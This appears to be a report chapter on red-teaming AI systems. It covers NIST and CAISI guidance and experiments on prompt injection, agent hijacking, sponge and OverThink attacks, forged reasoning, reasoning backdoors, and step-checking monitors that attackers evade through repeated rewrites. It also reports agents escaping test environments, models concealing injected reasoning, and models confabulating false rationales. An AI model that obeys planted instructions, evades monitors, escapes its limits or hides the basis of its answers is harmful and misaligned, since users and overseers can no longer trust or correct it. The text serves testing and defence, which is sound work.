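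MANAGE 1.4 recommends documenting the risk to buyers and end users that remains after the organisation has acted on the test results. It does not cover people who are neither, such as rejected job applicants, but other items in the framework cover the impact on them.

### Red teaming in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the AI Risk Management Framework to models that produce text, images or other content. It adds numbered actions to the framework's items. One action under MEASURE 2.7 recommends red teaming and lists the attacks to try, which the framework itself does not.

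The listed attacks include prompt injection, data poisoning, adversarial examples, copying a model and membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's data was used in training. If a firm trained its model only on the CVs of people dismissed for misconduct, revealing that someone's CV was in the training data could harm that person. The red team should also check whether an attacker could use the system against others, for example by getting a recruitment chatbot to write convincing phishing emails.

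The list also includes "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use far more computing time or energy than usual. Suppose a CV-ranking tool normally needs four seconds per CV, and an attacker writes one that takes four minutes. If the tool processes files one at a time, a hundred such CVs would block it for almost seven hours. Every ranking might still be correct, so testers would need to record processing times as well as scores to detect the attack. The AI Act's list of attacks in Article 15 does not name anything comparable.

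NIST also recommends red teaming under several other items. For privacy, it recommends trying to extract training data and confidential information. For bias, it suggests "counterfactual" prompts, which change one detail and keep the rest the same. A tester could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores.

The Profile also advises firms that adapt another company's model to verify that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) has not weakened the model's safeguards. For example, a model that usually ignores instructions hidden in documents might start obeying them after a recruitment firm trains it on past hiring decisions. The supplier's original test results would not reveal this change.

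For MEASURE 2.9, NIST suggests several ways of explaining a model's output, including removing words from the input to see what changes. If a CV's score falls from 90 to 50 when the tester deletes one invisible line, the tester has probably found a prompt injection. The test shows which part of the input affected the score, but not how the model processed it.

Other actions concern how the organisation runs the exercise and uses the results:

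- People who take part in red teaming should not be directly involved in developing the same model.
- The organisation should keep a record of the instructions it gave them.
- Whoever can approve the release should see the results of testing.
- The organisation should measure how many recommendations from its security checks it actually carries out.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If a firm's red team reports ten weaknesses and its engineers fix four, the rate is 40%, but a manager who sees only that "red teaming is complete" won't know that six weaknesses remain.

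The Profile does not recommend a specific number of attempts or an acceptable attack success rate. It covers only generative AI, so it is of little use to the maker of a lift-door camera that detects obstacles.

### Who should do the attacking

An appendix to the Profile describes four kinds of red team. The first consists of members of the public, who can bring experience that specialists lack. NIST considers this approach more effective with large groups. The second consists of experts in the field where people will use the system. The third combines both groups, which helps when specialists are hard to recruit, and experts can check or refine prompts that members of the public wrote. In the fourth, people work with a generative AI model that produces attacks, which can cost less than using people alone.

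Job seekers testing a CV-ranking tool might know which tricks are circulating on social media, while a recruiter could tell whether a doctored CV would get past a person skimming it. A language model could then produce 500 variations of whatever worked. NIST notes that people and AI may be better at finding different kinds of harm, so the ease of automating attacks is a poor reason to drop human testers altogether.

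In the appendix, NIST warns that current methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or badly matched to the way people will use a system. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes in wording can change a model's response. Attempts to break a model's restrictions may also reveal little about how reliably it does its ordinary job. For example, a CV-ranking tool could resist every hidden instruction and still be very poor at identifying good nurses.

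NIST recommends analysing red-team results further before basing decisions on them. It also describes field testing, in which people use the system in conditions like those planned for its release. With enough participants, field testing can help estimate how often a problem will occur, which open-ended red teaming can't.

### How NIST classifies attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2 E2025, provides the vocabulary for planning such tests. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

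The taxonomy mainly divides AI into predictive systems, which classify or score, and generative systems. A CV-ranking tool can be either, since an older product might use a statistical model trained on past hiring decisions and a newer one might prompt a language model for a score. Vassilev and colleagues point out that generative models can do predictive tasks, so the maker of the newer product should consult both halves of the taxonomy.

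They group attackers' goals as follows:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example for a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To stop others getting a timely, reliable service | Sponge examples delay every application |
| Integrity violation | To make the system produce the attacker's preferred output | Hidden text moves a weak candidate to first place |
| Privacy compromise | To obtain restricted information | A recruitment chatbot reveals other applicants' details |
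| Misuse enablement (generative AI only) | To get round the owner's restrictions | A recruiter persuades the tool to rank people by age |

An attacker can use one technique for several goals. Hidden text in a CV could tell the model to rank the applicant first, to carry out a long and pointless task before answering, or to include another candidate's address in its summary. Testers who try only the first version, even 300 times, have tested only one of these goals.

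An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can control, such as training data, the model itself or the source code. For generative AI, the list includes "resource control", the ability to change material that the model will read. Every applicant has this control over their own CV, but very few can control the training data. A small firm that goes through the capabilities this way can justify spending most of its testing time on doctored CVs.

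Vassilev and colleagues use the usual division of attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. Their white-box category includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defences are in place. For instance, a tester who knows that the converter removes white text can next try very pale grey text or tiny letters behind a logo. This is a much harder test for the converter than repeating the attack it was built to stop, and it is closer to what a determined applicant would do after a few rejections.

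Each class of attack also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. If a red team includes these identifiers in its report, a customer or assessor can more easily see which attacks the team tried and which it left out, whatever names the team used for them.

### Why NIST expects some attacks to succeed

Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on language models to one design problem. The model receives its instructions and the data it should work on through the same channel, so it can't reliably distinguish the two. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

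The report describes several ways of hiding an injection, and each could become a test case. An attacker can put the injection in a part of the document that people don't see, or encode it and ask the model to decode it. A short injection can also direct the model to a web page with more instructions. If the tool follows links, testers could try this with a CV that links to an applicant's portfolio.

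Existing defences do not give full protection, so the researchers suggest designing systems on the assumption that some injections will work. A firm could have one model copy qualifications and years of experience from each CV into a fixed form, and have a second model rank applicants using only the form. Hidden text might still corrupt an entry, but it would have fewer ways to influence the ranking. The test plan should include attempts to corrupt the form's entries, because an applicant whose two years of experience are recorded as twelve could rank higher without giving the second model any instructions.

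The researchers also want people who propose a defence to try hard to break it, because many defences look strong at first and then fail against attacks their inventors didn't consider. Results from different papers are difficult to compare because good benchmarks are scarce and the papers often rely on different assumptions.

A defence can also make a system perform worse. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy, robustness and other qualities together. Suppose a filter cuts the attack success rate from 8% to 2% but rejects one legitimate CV in ten because of unusual formatting. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the firm weighs the two kinds of error, and the researchers deliberately make no recommendation on acceptable risk.

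### Attacks on agents

An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects and gives it the results. A recruitment agent might read applications, search a calendar and email candidates to arrange interviews. In a short section on agents, the 2025 taxonomy describes them as open to the same attacks as other generative systems, but with worse consequences, because an agent can run code or send private data to a stranger. It describes research on their security as at an early stage.

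NIST is now giving agents much more attention. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft new edition of the taxonomy, which NIST (2026) describes as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and ways to mitigate them. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term an executive order told federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents. It is open for comment until 18 December (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*), so the 2025 edition remains safer to cite in a test plan for now.

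### The ARIA pilot

NIST has also tried out some of its recommendations. In the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, it examined AI applications at three levels: model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming in which people tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testing in which people used them for realistic tasks (NIST, 2025).

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. One application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around dietary needs, and a third gave travel advice. Red-teamers might try to get a recipe containing an ingredient the user couldn't eat, or directions for an impossible drive, such as from San Diego to Honolulu.

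An application could also fail by withholding information it was allowed to give. The same rule would be sensible for other tests, because without it a CV-ranking tool that rejected every file would be scored as having resisted every attack.

NIST combined people's judgements of the conversations with testers' questionnaire answers to produce risk scores from 0 to 10. A higher score means more risk to validity and reliability:

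| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because each did a different task. Comparing a single application's results across the levels of testing is more informative. The travel application appeared almost free of risk when tested with fixed prompts, but the red team found more risk. The meal-planning application had by far its worst result with fixed prompts, and the television application had its worst with ordinary users.

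In all three cases, the overall score equals the highest of the three separate scores. Averaging them would have hidden the meal planner's poor result. The scores are based on limited data, since the fixed set for meal planning had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs. The scores are better evidence for using several kinds of test than for the safety of any particular application.

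The pilot also shows how hard it can be to decide whether an attack has worked. Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations. Before calibration, their answers on whether an application had broken its rules included 185 "yes", 445 "no" and 111 "unable to determine". A firm that reports an attack success rate should therefore explain who judged the attempts and how it treated the doubtful ones. For a CV-ranking tool, it is much easier to judge whether a candidate reached the shortlist than whether the tool gave misleading advice.

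### The agent-hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes a more direct test of resistance to attack. "Hijacking" here means indirect prompt injection against an agent.

The evaluators tested agents based on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and then encounters data containing instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

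CAISI added scenarios with more serious consequences, in which the attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted website, send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. The evaluators often succeeded at all three.

They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, to develop attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and tested them on a separate set, because an attack refined on a particular task may work only on that task. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, for which the team had not designed them.

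The model was the same in both measurements. A provider that ran only the older attacks could have truthfully reported a rate of 11% and still been badly wrong about its exposure to a skilled attacker. The maker of a CV-ranking tool therefore needs someone to invent new attacks against the current version, in addition to repeating a fixed list.

The evaluators then looked at five malicious tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate and likely damage varied widely by task. Running a malicious script, which had a high success rate, can give an attacker control of the user's computer, while sending an innocuous email to a stranger is only a nuisance. CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average.

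Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the team also tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

If each attack had an independent 57% chance of success on every attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, but only 80% did. This suggests that some attacks almost never work, however often they are repeated, while others work almost every time. A provider therefore has to repeat attacks to measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because it can't calculate this from the average success rate of single attempts.

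The percentages are out of date because the model is more than two years old, but the problem persisted in later models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the first tests, analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack against each model.

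The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. A recruitment firm choosing a supplier should therefore ask for security results rather than infer security from general benchmarks. Attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A firm that wants a demanding set of ready-made attacks should look for ones that have succeeded against a robust model.

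A model can still be usable if one hijacking attempt in thousands succeeds, but the damage an attacker could do after a successful hijack deserves as much attention as the success rate.

### Other work in 2025 and 2026

NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework, but the 2023 text still applies. NIST is also extending its older cybersecurity guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems, to particular uses of AI, including agents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

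CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026, it and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training or testing of AI agents. The practices apply when an agent acts without instruction and undermines the limits its operator set, as happened in several of that summer's escapes from test environments. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government and confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes.

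These practices are for developers of the most advanced models, but smaller firms can use the same ideas. For example, a firm testing a recruitment agent that can send email should know in advance who will stop the test if a message reaches a real employer. NIST also intends to update its general incident-response guide to cover AI and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind the plan warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

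In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers don't see. Keeping the data secret helps prevent developers from training a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, as they can with published test sets. Such training makes the score overstate how well the model will handle new questions.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

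NIST's publications do not create legal duties by themselves. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy sets no legal standard and provides no legal defence. Only a legislature, a government buyer or a contract can give such guidance legal effect.

Government purchasing is the best-established way for NIST guidance to become binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, which contractors must implement under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. The proposed AI overlays build on SP 800-53, so they could become binding in the same way if purchasing rules adopt them. A private customer can do much the same through a contract clause. For example, a supermarket chain could require its CV-ranking supplier to carry out the red-teaming actions in the Generative AI Profile, even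 though the Profile itself is voluntary.

State law can protect companies that test their AI systems instead of requiring them to test. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including systems intended to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, which expressly includes adversarial testing and red teaming, whether or not it followed NIST guidance. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it has a defence only if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

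Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a defence to a company that found a violation, for example through adversarial testing, fixed it, and also complied with the NIST framework or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so a company should check the current text before relying on the defence.

Both defences reward a company for looking for its own failures. Without them, a lawyer might advise against red teaming because the report could become evidence in court. The protection applies only to claims under the relevant state law, and following NIST's guidance gives no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. A provider that sells in both the US and the EU can reuse its test results, but it has to show separately that they meet the European requirements.

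## What is an attack on reasoning, and what have experiments shown?

An attack on reasoning targets the steps a model takes to reach its answer, though the answer may still be correct. Such attacks can fall under several headings of NIST's taxonomy. Researchers have tested them mostly on maths problems, factual questions and puzzles. How far the results apply to a CV-ranking tool is often a matter of judgement.

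### Entry, target and visible failure

Such an attack can be described by where it enters the system, what it targets, and where the failure appears. Suppose an applicant hides text in a CV that leads a ranking tool to count a two-week course as two years' experience. The attack enters through the input and targets a step in the reasoning, and the failure appears as a score that is too high. If the hidden text is instead an instruction to give full marks, the attack targets the answer directly, but the entry point is the same and the failure still appears in the score.

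Attacks on reasoning overlap with ordinary prompt injections. A reasoning model may discuss an injected instruction, such as a demand for full marks, in its trace before obeying it, so many ordinary injections also affect the model's reasoning.

Most attacks on reasoning enter through an input or through training data, and the word "reasoning" describes only the target. A PDF converter that strips out white text therefore protects the reasoning too. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's reasoning as safe if its steps are logically consistent, it is no longer than the question warrants, and planted content does not divert it. The third condition applies whether the planted content is in the input, in a document the model retrieves or in the intermediate steps.

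The experiments fall into five classes:

| Class | Usual way in | Where the failure shows | Would a test of answers alone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context that biases a judgement | Earlier conversation, or documents the model reads | Later answers shift | Only if testers compare the same case with and without the earlier material |
| Needless reasoning | Documents the model reads | Time and cost | Usually not |
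| Forged reasoning | The trace itself | The answer changes, or the trace gets longer | Yes, if testers know what the answer should be |
| Hidden rules (backdoors) | Training data, standing instructions or worked examples | Answers go wrong only when a trigger is present | Only if a test case contains the trigger |
| Sound-looking rationale for a corrupted answer | A planted answer, or tampering with the model | The answer is wrong but the explanation is persuasive | Only if testers know the right answer |

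The last column matters a great deal for recruitment, where there is often no agreed right answer.

### Context that biases a judgement

A model's earlier conversation can influence its later judgements. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) sampled 300 five-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users with opinions. The model took the same position in the first and last turns in only 31.5% of them. In 44.0%, it moved from a position that didn't match the user's to one that did. Another AI model classified the positions, so the figures depend on its judgement. Some changes of position may also have been reasonable responses to a good argument.

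A model's views can shift without anyone arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 shifted strongly under debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' stated views and behaviour did not always change together, so a recruiter can't rely on asking a hiring tool whether it has become biased.

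Attackers may need only a short run of earlier verdicts to bias a model's judgement. *AMEL* (2026) used about 84,000 calls to language models to test whether such a run affects the next verdict. The models judged the same items with no history and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which went the same way. The effect stayed roughly constant as the history grew. If CV-ranking tools behave similarly, five rejections in a row could bias the next score about as much as fifty would. The 2025 finding that context shifts judgements has held up better than the idea that the shift keeps growing.

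Many test plans would miss this class because they open a new session for each CV. A better test scores the same CV in a fresh session and again after a run of weak applicants.

### Needless reasoning

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider can make a reasoning model do far more work than a question needs. They added a laborious but harmless puzzle to material the model would consult, such as a web page, and left the user's question unchanged. They counted reasoning tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and bill for text, and checked whether the answers were still correct.

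The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported slowdowns of up to 46 times. A 2026 revision covers nine models. These are some of its results for short factual passages and for murder mysteries, which take several steps of deduction:

| Model | Reasoning, factual passages | Accuracy, factual passages | Reasoning, murder mysteries | Accuracy, murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 46× | 100% → 100% | 6× | 74% → 72% |
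| DeepSeek-R1 | 20× | 100% → 100% | 2× | 58% → 52% |
| GPT-5 | 20× | 100% → 99% | 6× | 80% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 39× | 97% → 97% | 5× | 58% → 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20× | 97% → 98% | 3× | 80% → 66% |

A tester who looked only at the answers would have found almost nothing wrong on the factual passages. On the mysteries, most models did somewhat worse and Gemini 2.5 did better, but the researchers used only 150 stories across three kinds of task, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

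The factor of 46 comes from a factual passage on which o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens without the attack and about 7,440 with it. On the other tasks, o1 also used between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens under attack, but it used more than 160 without it. The puzzle thus added a fairly constant amount of work, and the ratio was largest where the original task was easiest. At o1's price in early 2025, $60 per million output tokens, the extra reasoning cost about 44 cents a question. Testers should therefore report the added tokens as well as the ratio.

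The attack still works on newer models. Under attack, GPT-5 wrote about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models have become more vulnerable. This is convincing for the OpenAI models because they used almost the same number of tokens without the attack. The Claude comparison is of totals under attack, so part of the difference may be that the newer model normally reasons at greater length.

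Coding agents vary more. In the worst cases, reasoning increased by a factor of 12.7 in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 in Claude Code. Claude Code hardly reacted to two of the three kinds of poisoned file. All the agents' programs passed their tests in every condition, so someone checking only the finished software would have approved it.

The researchers also tried several defences. Three products that screen inputs for attacks flagged nothing, probably because the puzzles contained nothing forbidden. The researchers then used a language model to remove anything in the documents that was irrelevant to the question. When the attackers had used an all-purpose puzzle, filtering left the extra reasoning in place and reduced accuracy from 60% to zero. When they had adapted the puzzle to the document's subject, filtering removed the extra reasoning but halved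 accuracy, because it also removed information the model needed.

Paraphrasing the documents worked better. Against the all-purpose puzzle, it brought the amount of reasoning below the normal level, with accuracy at 50%. Against the tailored puzzle, reasoning was still 1.5 times the normal level and accuracy fell to 40%. Kumar and colleagues call the common defences "largely ineffective", which seems too harsh for paraphrasing. The first version of their paper had recommended both filtering and paraphrasing.

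*Chatter Attack* (2026) describes a newer attack of the same type, which also lengthens models' output on general-knowledge and programming questions. The defences tested, including instructions to reason briefly, reduced the added length but did not remove it.

Like NIST's sponge examples, the attack can't be detected from scores alone, so the maker of a CV-ranking tool should also count tokens. Many providers can do this even if their supplier hides the reasoning trace, because they pay for the hidden tokens.

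### Forged reasoning

In a "thought injection" experiment, researchers write a passage into the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue as if the passage were its own. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* with the open models DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which each model almost always included one particular item. The forged passage gave a reason to leave that item out.

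The expected item appeared in more than 99% of answers without interference, but with forged reasoning it appeared in 7% to 14% of answers from the Qwen models and 26% to 44% from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the forged reasons were plausible and others were absurd expressions of hatred for humans. DeepSeek-R1 followed the absurd ones more often, perhaps more because of their wording than their content, since they used "must" while the plausible ones mostly used "should".

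When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often did not mention the forged passage. Depending on the model, they acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases when the forged reasons were absurd, otherwise giving unrelated explanations, and in 14% to 71% when the reasons were plausible. These rates may exaggerate concealment because the researchers apparently asked the question after all 30,000 runs with forged reasoning, including those where the model ignored the passage and named the item anyway.

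von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a more reassuring result. They took correct reasoning from nine open models, changed it at one of five points and let the same model carry on. The changes included false mathematical facts, wrong steps and random characters. Across nearly three million continuations in maths, science and logic, the models mostly recovered and still gave the right answer. Larger models did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

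Recovering from some changes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning also reduced accuracy. The rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which seem to help models notice their mistakes.

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, each with an answer that the model could check. Hao and colleagues asked for opinions, where nothing in the question contradicts the forged reason. Scoring a CV involves both kinds of task. A model can recalculate an applicant's years of experience from the dates, but it has no comparable way to check a forged remark that the applicant "seems unreliable". Evidence that models recover when solving maths problems is therefore only weak evidence that they would recover when scoring CVs.

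An applicant can't normally write in the trace, but someone who runs the model or controls the software that passes text to and from it could, such as an insider at the recruitment firm. When Hao and colleagues put the same passage in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's request instead of its own decision. They tested only open models, because the developers of closed models don't give outsiders access to the trace.

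*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) uses "thought injection" in a different sense, to mean using an ordinary prompt to get a model to produce forbidden material in its deliberation, even though its final response is a refusal. A tester who checked only for a refusal would count this as a success for the safeguards. The paper gives examples from DeepSeek-R1 but no success rates, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

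### Hidden rules and persuasive rationales

A backdoor in a model's reasoning is a hidden rule that applies only when a trigger is present. For example, a CV-ranking model might treat an invented certificate as proof of ten years' experience. The attacker can plant the rule in training data, in standing instructions or in worked examples that the model imitates. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) concerns targeted poisoning of the training data for models that learn to reason step by step.

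As with other kinds of poisoning, tests with ordinary CVs would probably miss it. Reading the traces from those tests wouldn't help either, since the rule leaves no sign until something activates it.

To produce a sound-looking rationale, the model starts with a conclusion and constructs an argument for it. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that rejects an applicant because of a protected characteristic, then justifies the decision by falsely claiming that the applicant lacks a qualification. Someone who saw only the decision and the explanation might accept both, but comparing the explanation with the application would expose the false claim.

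*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a case in which researchers planted a false belief in a small reasoning model about what a user had requested. The user had asked for a haiku about a quark, and the planted topic was antibiotics. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that the user had corrected the request, which never happened, and then produced a poem about antibiotics. The trace was coherent and explained the answer, so a reader could detect the problem only by checking the trace against the original request.

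Attacks on reasoning make human oversight particularly difficult. A recruiter may be less likely to look at a CV again when its low score comes with three good-sounding reasons than when it comes with no explanation.

### Checking individual steps

If an attack corrupts a step, a checker that reads every step might find it. Guo and colleagues built TraceGuard for this purpose. It is a set of small models that read the question, the trace and the answer, and label each step as supported or unsupported by what came before. The first unsupported step is where the reasoning broke. The system covers three classes of threat:

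- In *fallacy corruption*, the attacker introduces a rule or premise that the task doesn't justify.
- In *latent manipulation*, a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning.
- In *post-hoc rationalisation*, the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated steps, or the model settles on it first and reasons backwards.

The researchers tested the checkers on 4,100 examples of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning. They used a strict F1 score, which penalises missed attacks and false alarms and counts a verdict as correct only if every step has the right label. A checker with 4 billion parameters scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on the three classes, while an untrained model five times larger scored 32 to 42.

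That comparison makes TraceGuard look a little better than it is. The same small model scored between 51 and 69 before any special training, so the larger model was a weak baseline. GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial model given only instructions, scored above 99. TraceGuard's main advantage is therefore that a company can run it quickly on its own hardware without sending applicants' data to someone else.

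Its results also worsen under more realistic conditions. After full training, three of the checkers raised false alarms on 7% to 14% of sound reasoning. At 7%, a firm processing 1,000 honest applications would have 70 unnecessary alarms to review. The researchers then let an attacker rewrite each corrupted trace up to 20 times, seeing only whether the checker had approved each version. Between 27% and 38% of the attacks got through. The untrained versions let through 80% to 88%, so the training helped considerably. But the researchers started with traces that both versions had caught, and a real attacker would also benefit from the ones the checker missed at first.

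Training on one kind of attack carried over well to the other two, but training on one subject did not carry over well to other subjects. A checker trained only on common-sense questions lost 48 points on symbolic puzzles. A recruitment firm would therefore probably need its own labelled examples, and people would disagree about some of the labels, because whether "managed a team of six" supports "has leadership potential" is much less certain than whether a sum is correct.

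TraceGuard excludes attacks that only add needless computation, such as OverThink, because each step of that computation can be valid. It also can't detect computation that the trace omits or misrepresents, and it requires access to the trace, which many firms that rent a model don't have.

Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach without special training. Human annotators first labelled the errors in 4,155 traces, some from ordinary maths questions and others from four known attacks. Many attacks left a recognisable pattern. In one attack, which traps the model in repetition, about 70% of errors were loops. On ordinary competition maths, less than 2% of errors were loops, drifting off the subject or jumping to a conclusion.

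A loop is therefore a useful warning sign, but other errors are harder to attribute to an attack. When an attacker planted a wrong answer in the prompt, nearly half the errors were miscalculations, compared with a quarter of the errors made without an attack. Under OverThink, three-quarters of the errors were misreadings of the question, which also happen without an attack.

The researchers then gave language models the list of error types and asked them to monitor each step. In 87% of faulty traces, the best model found the exact step where the first error occurred, compared with 36% for an existing method for spotting factual errors. This supports checking the logic as well as the facts, though even the best model missed the right step in about one in eight faulty traces.

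### Aydin's seven categories

Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes a broader framework. Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability (the "CIA" in the title). Aydin adds trust, meaning that the system's claims deserve belief, and autonomy, meaning that people keep their own judgement when they use the system.

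The evidence on AI comes from 12,180 trials on seven models. Each trial belonged to one of seven categories and took place under normal conditions, under attack, or under attack with a defence. The defences were based on a protocol called "Think First, Verify Always".

| Category | What goes wrong | Median attack success | Risk score before defence (0–10) | Median effect of the defence on attack success |
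|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority hallucination | The model invents sources | 93.1% | 9.33 | No change |
| Context poisoning | Biased information shifts its position | 86.7% | 8.91 | 8% reduction |
| Goal misalignment | Conflicting aims spoil its decisions | 66.7% | 5.65 | No change |
| Identity confusion | It adopts a role that overrides its limits | 21.7% | 0.00 | 100% reduction |
| Source interference | It accepts planted false claims | 55.9% | 5.21 | 32% increase |
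| Cognitive overflow | It loses important points in a mass of material | 93.3% | 10.00 | 67% reduction |
| Attention hijacking | Emotional framing changes its decision | 94.4% | 9.64 | 2% reduction |

The paper's main finding is that the same defence can help one model and harm another, with effects ranging from a 96% reduction in vulnerability to a 135% increase, which would raise an attack success rate of 20% to 47%. But these extremes come from different categories. The 96% reduction was for attention hijacking, where the median reduction was only 2%, so one model must have responded far better than most. The 135% increase was for source interference, where telling models to verify claims had no measurable effect at best. The table also lists a median reduction of 100% for identity confusion, which seems inconsistent with the stated maximum of 96%.

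It is still plausible that defences can backfire. When Kumar and colleagues filtered documents to stop OverThink, accuracy fell sharply in one condition. But none of the 2026 experiments above repeats Aydin's tests, so the evidence for the size of the effect comes from one independent researcher, who also devised the categories and the scoring.

The study measures reasoning rather indirectly. For authority hallucination, Aydin checked whether the identifiers of cited publications were valid. This check is objective, but a real publication can be irrelevant to the claim, and a model can reason badly without citing anything. The other measures, such as changes of position and the accuracy of decisions, also assess the model's output, not the steps that led to it. The study is therefore better evidence that manipulation can affect a model's answers than that the reasoning itself went wrong.

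Aydin also limited responses to 500 tokens. In the OverThink experiments, several models used more than that on a simple factual question without any attack, so the limit may have cut some reasoning short. The results for context poisoning are also hard to reconcile, because the median attack success rate was 86.7% but the average drift per turn was close to zero.

The most serious problem is the risk score. For each category, Aydin multiplies the attack success rate by the impact and by a factor for how much the models differ. The result is then rescaled so that the lowest of the seven categories gets 0 and the highest gets 10:

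score = 10 × (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

Identity confusion gets a risk score of zero because it had the lowest result, although the attack worked more than one time in five. The remaining risk after a defence is this score multiplied by the ratio of the attack's success rate with the defence to its success rate without it. For identity confusion, the remaining risk is therefore always zero, even if the defence makes the attack succeed more often.

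The scale also can't show general improvement. If a firm halved the attack success rate in all seven categories, every score before defence would stay the same, because the lowest and highest results would halve too. And because Aydin set the impact to 1 throughout, a minor nuisance counts as much as a lost job.

### Cognitive penetration testing

In penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its computer systems before criminals do. Aydin proposes an equivalent for reasoning, called cognitive penetration testing. In the paper's abstract, Aydin argues that it should be a governance requirement before deployment, but in the conclusion presents it more cautiously as one way to check whether a system is ready.

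An organisation would start with the published rates for the seven categories, then test how susceptible its own model is and whether each defence works. It would rank the remaining risks and set conditions for release. A score below 5 would allow normal deployment with monitoring. Between 7 and 9, the organisation would have to restrict the uses, keep testing and require human oversight. Above 9, it would have to reduce the risk first. Aydin offers these limits only as illustrations, and a firm shouldn't use them to approve anything, because the score gives zero to a successful attack.

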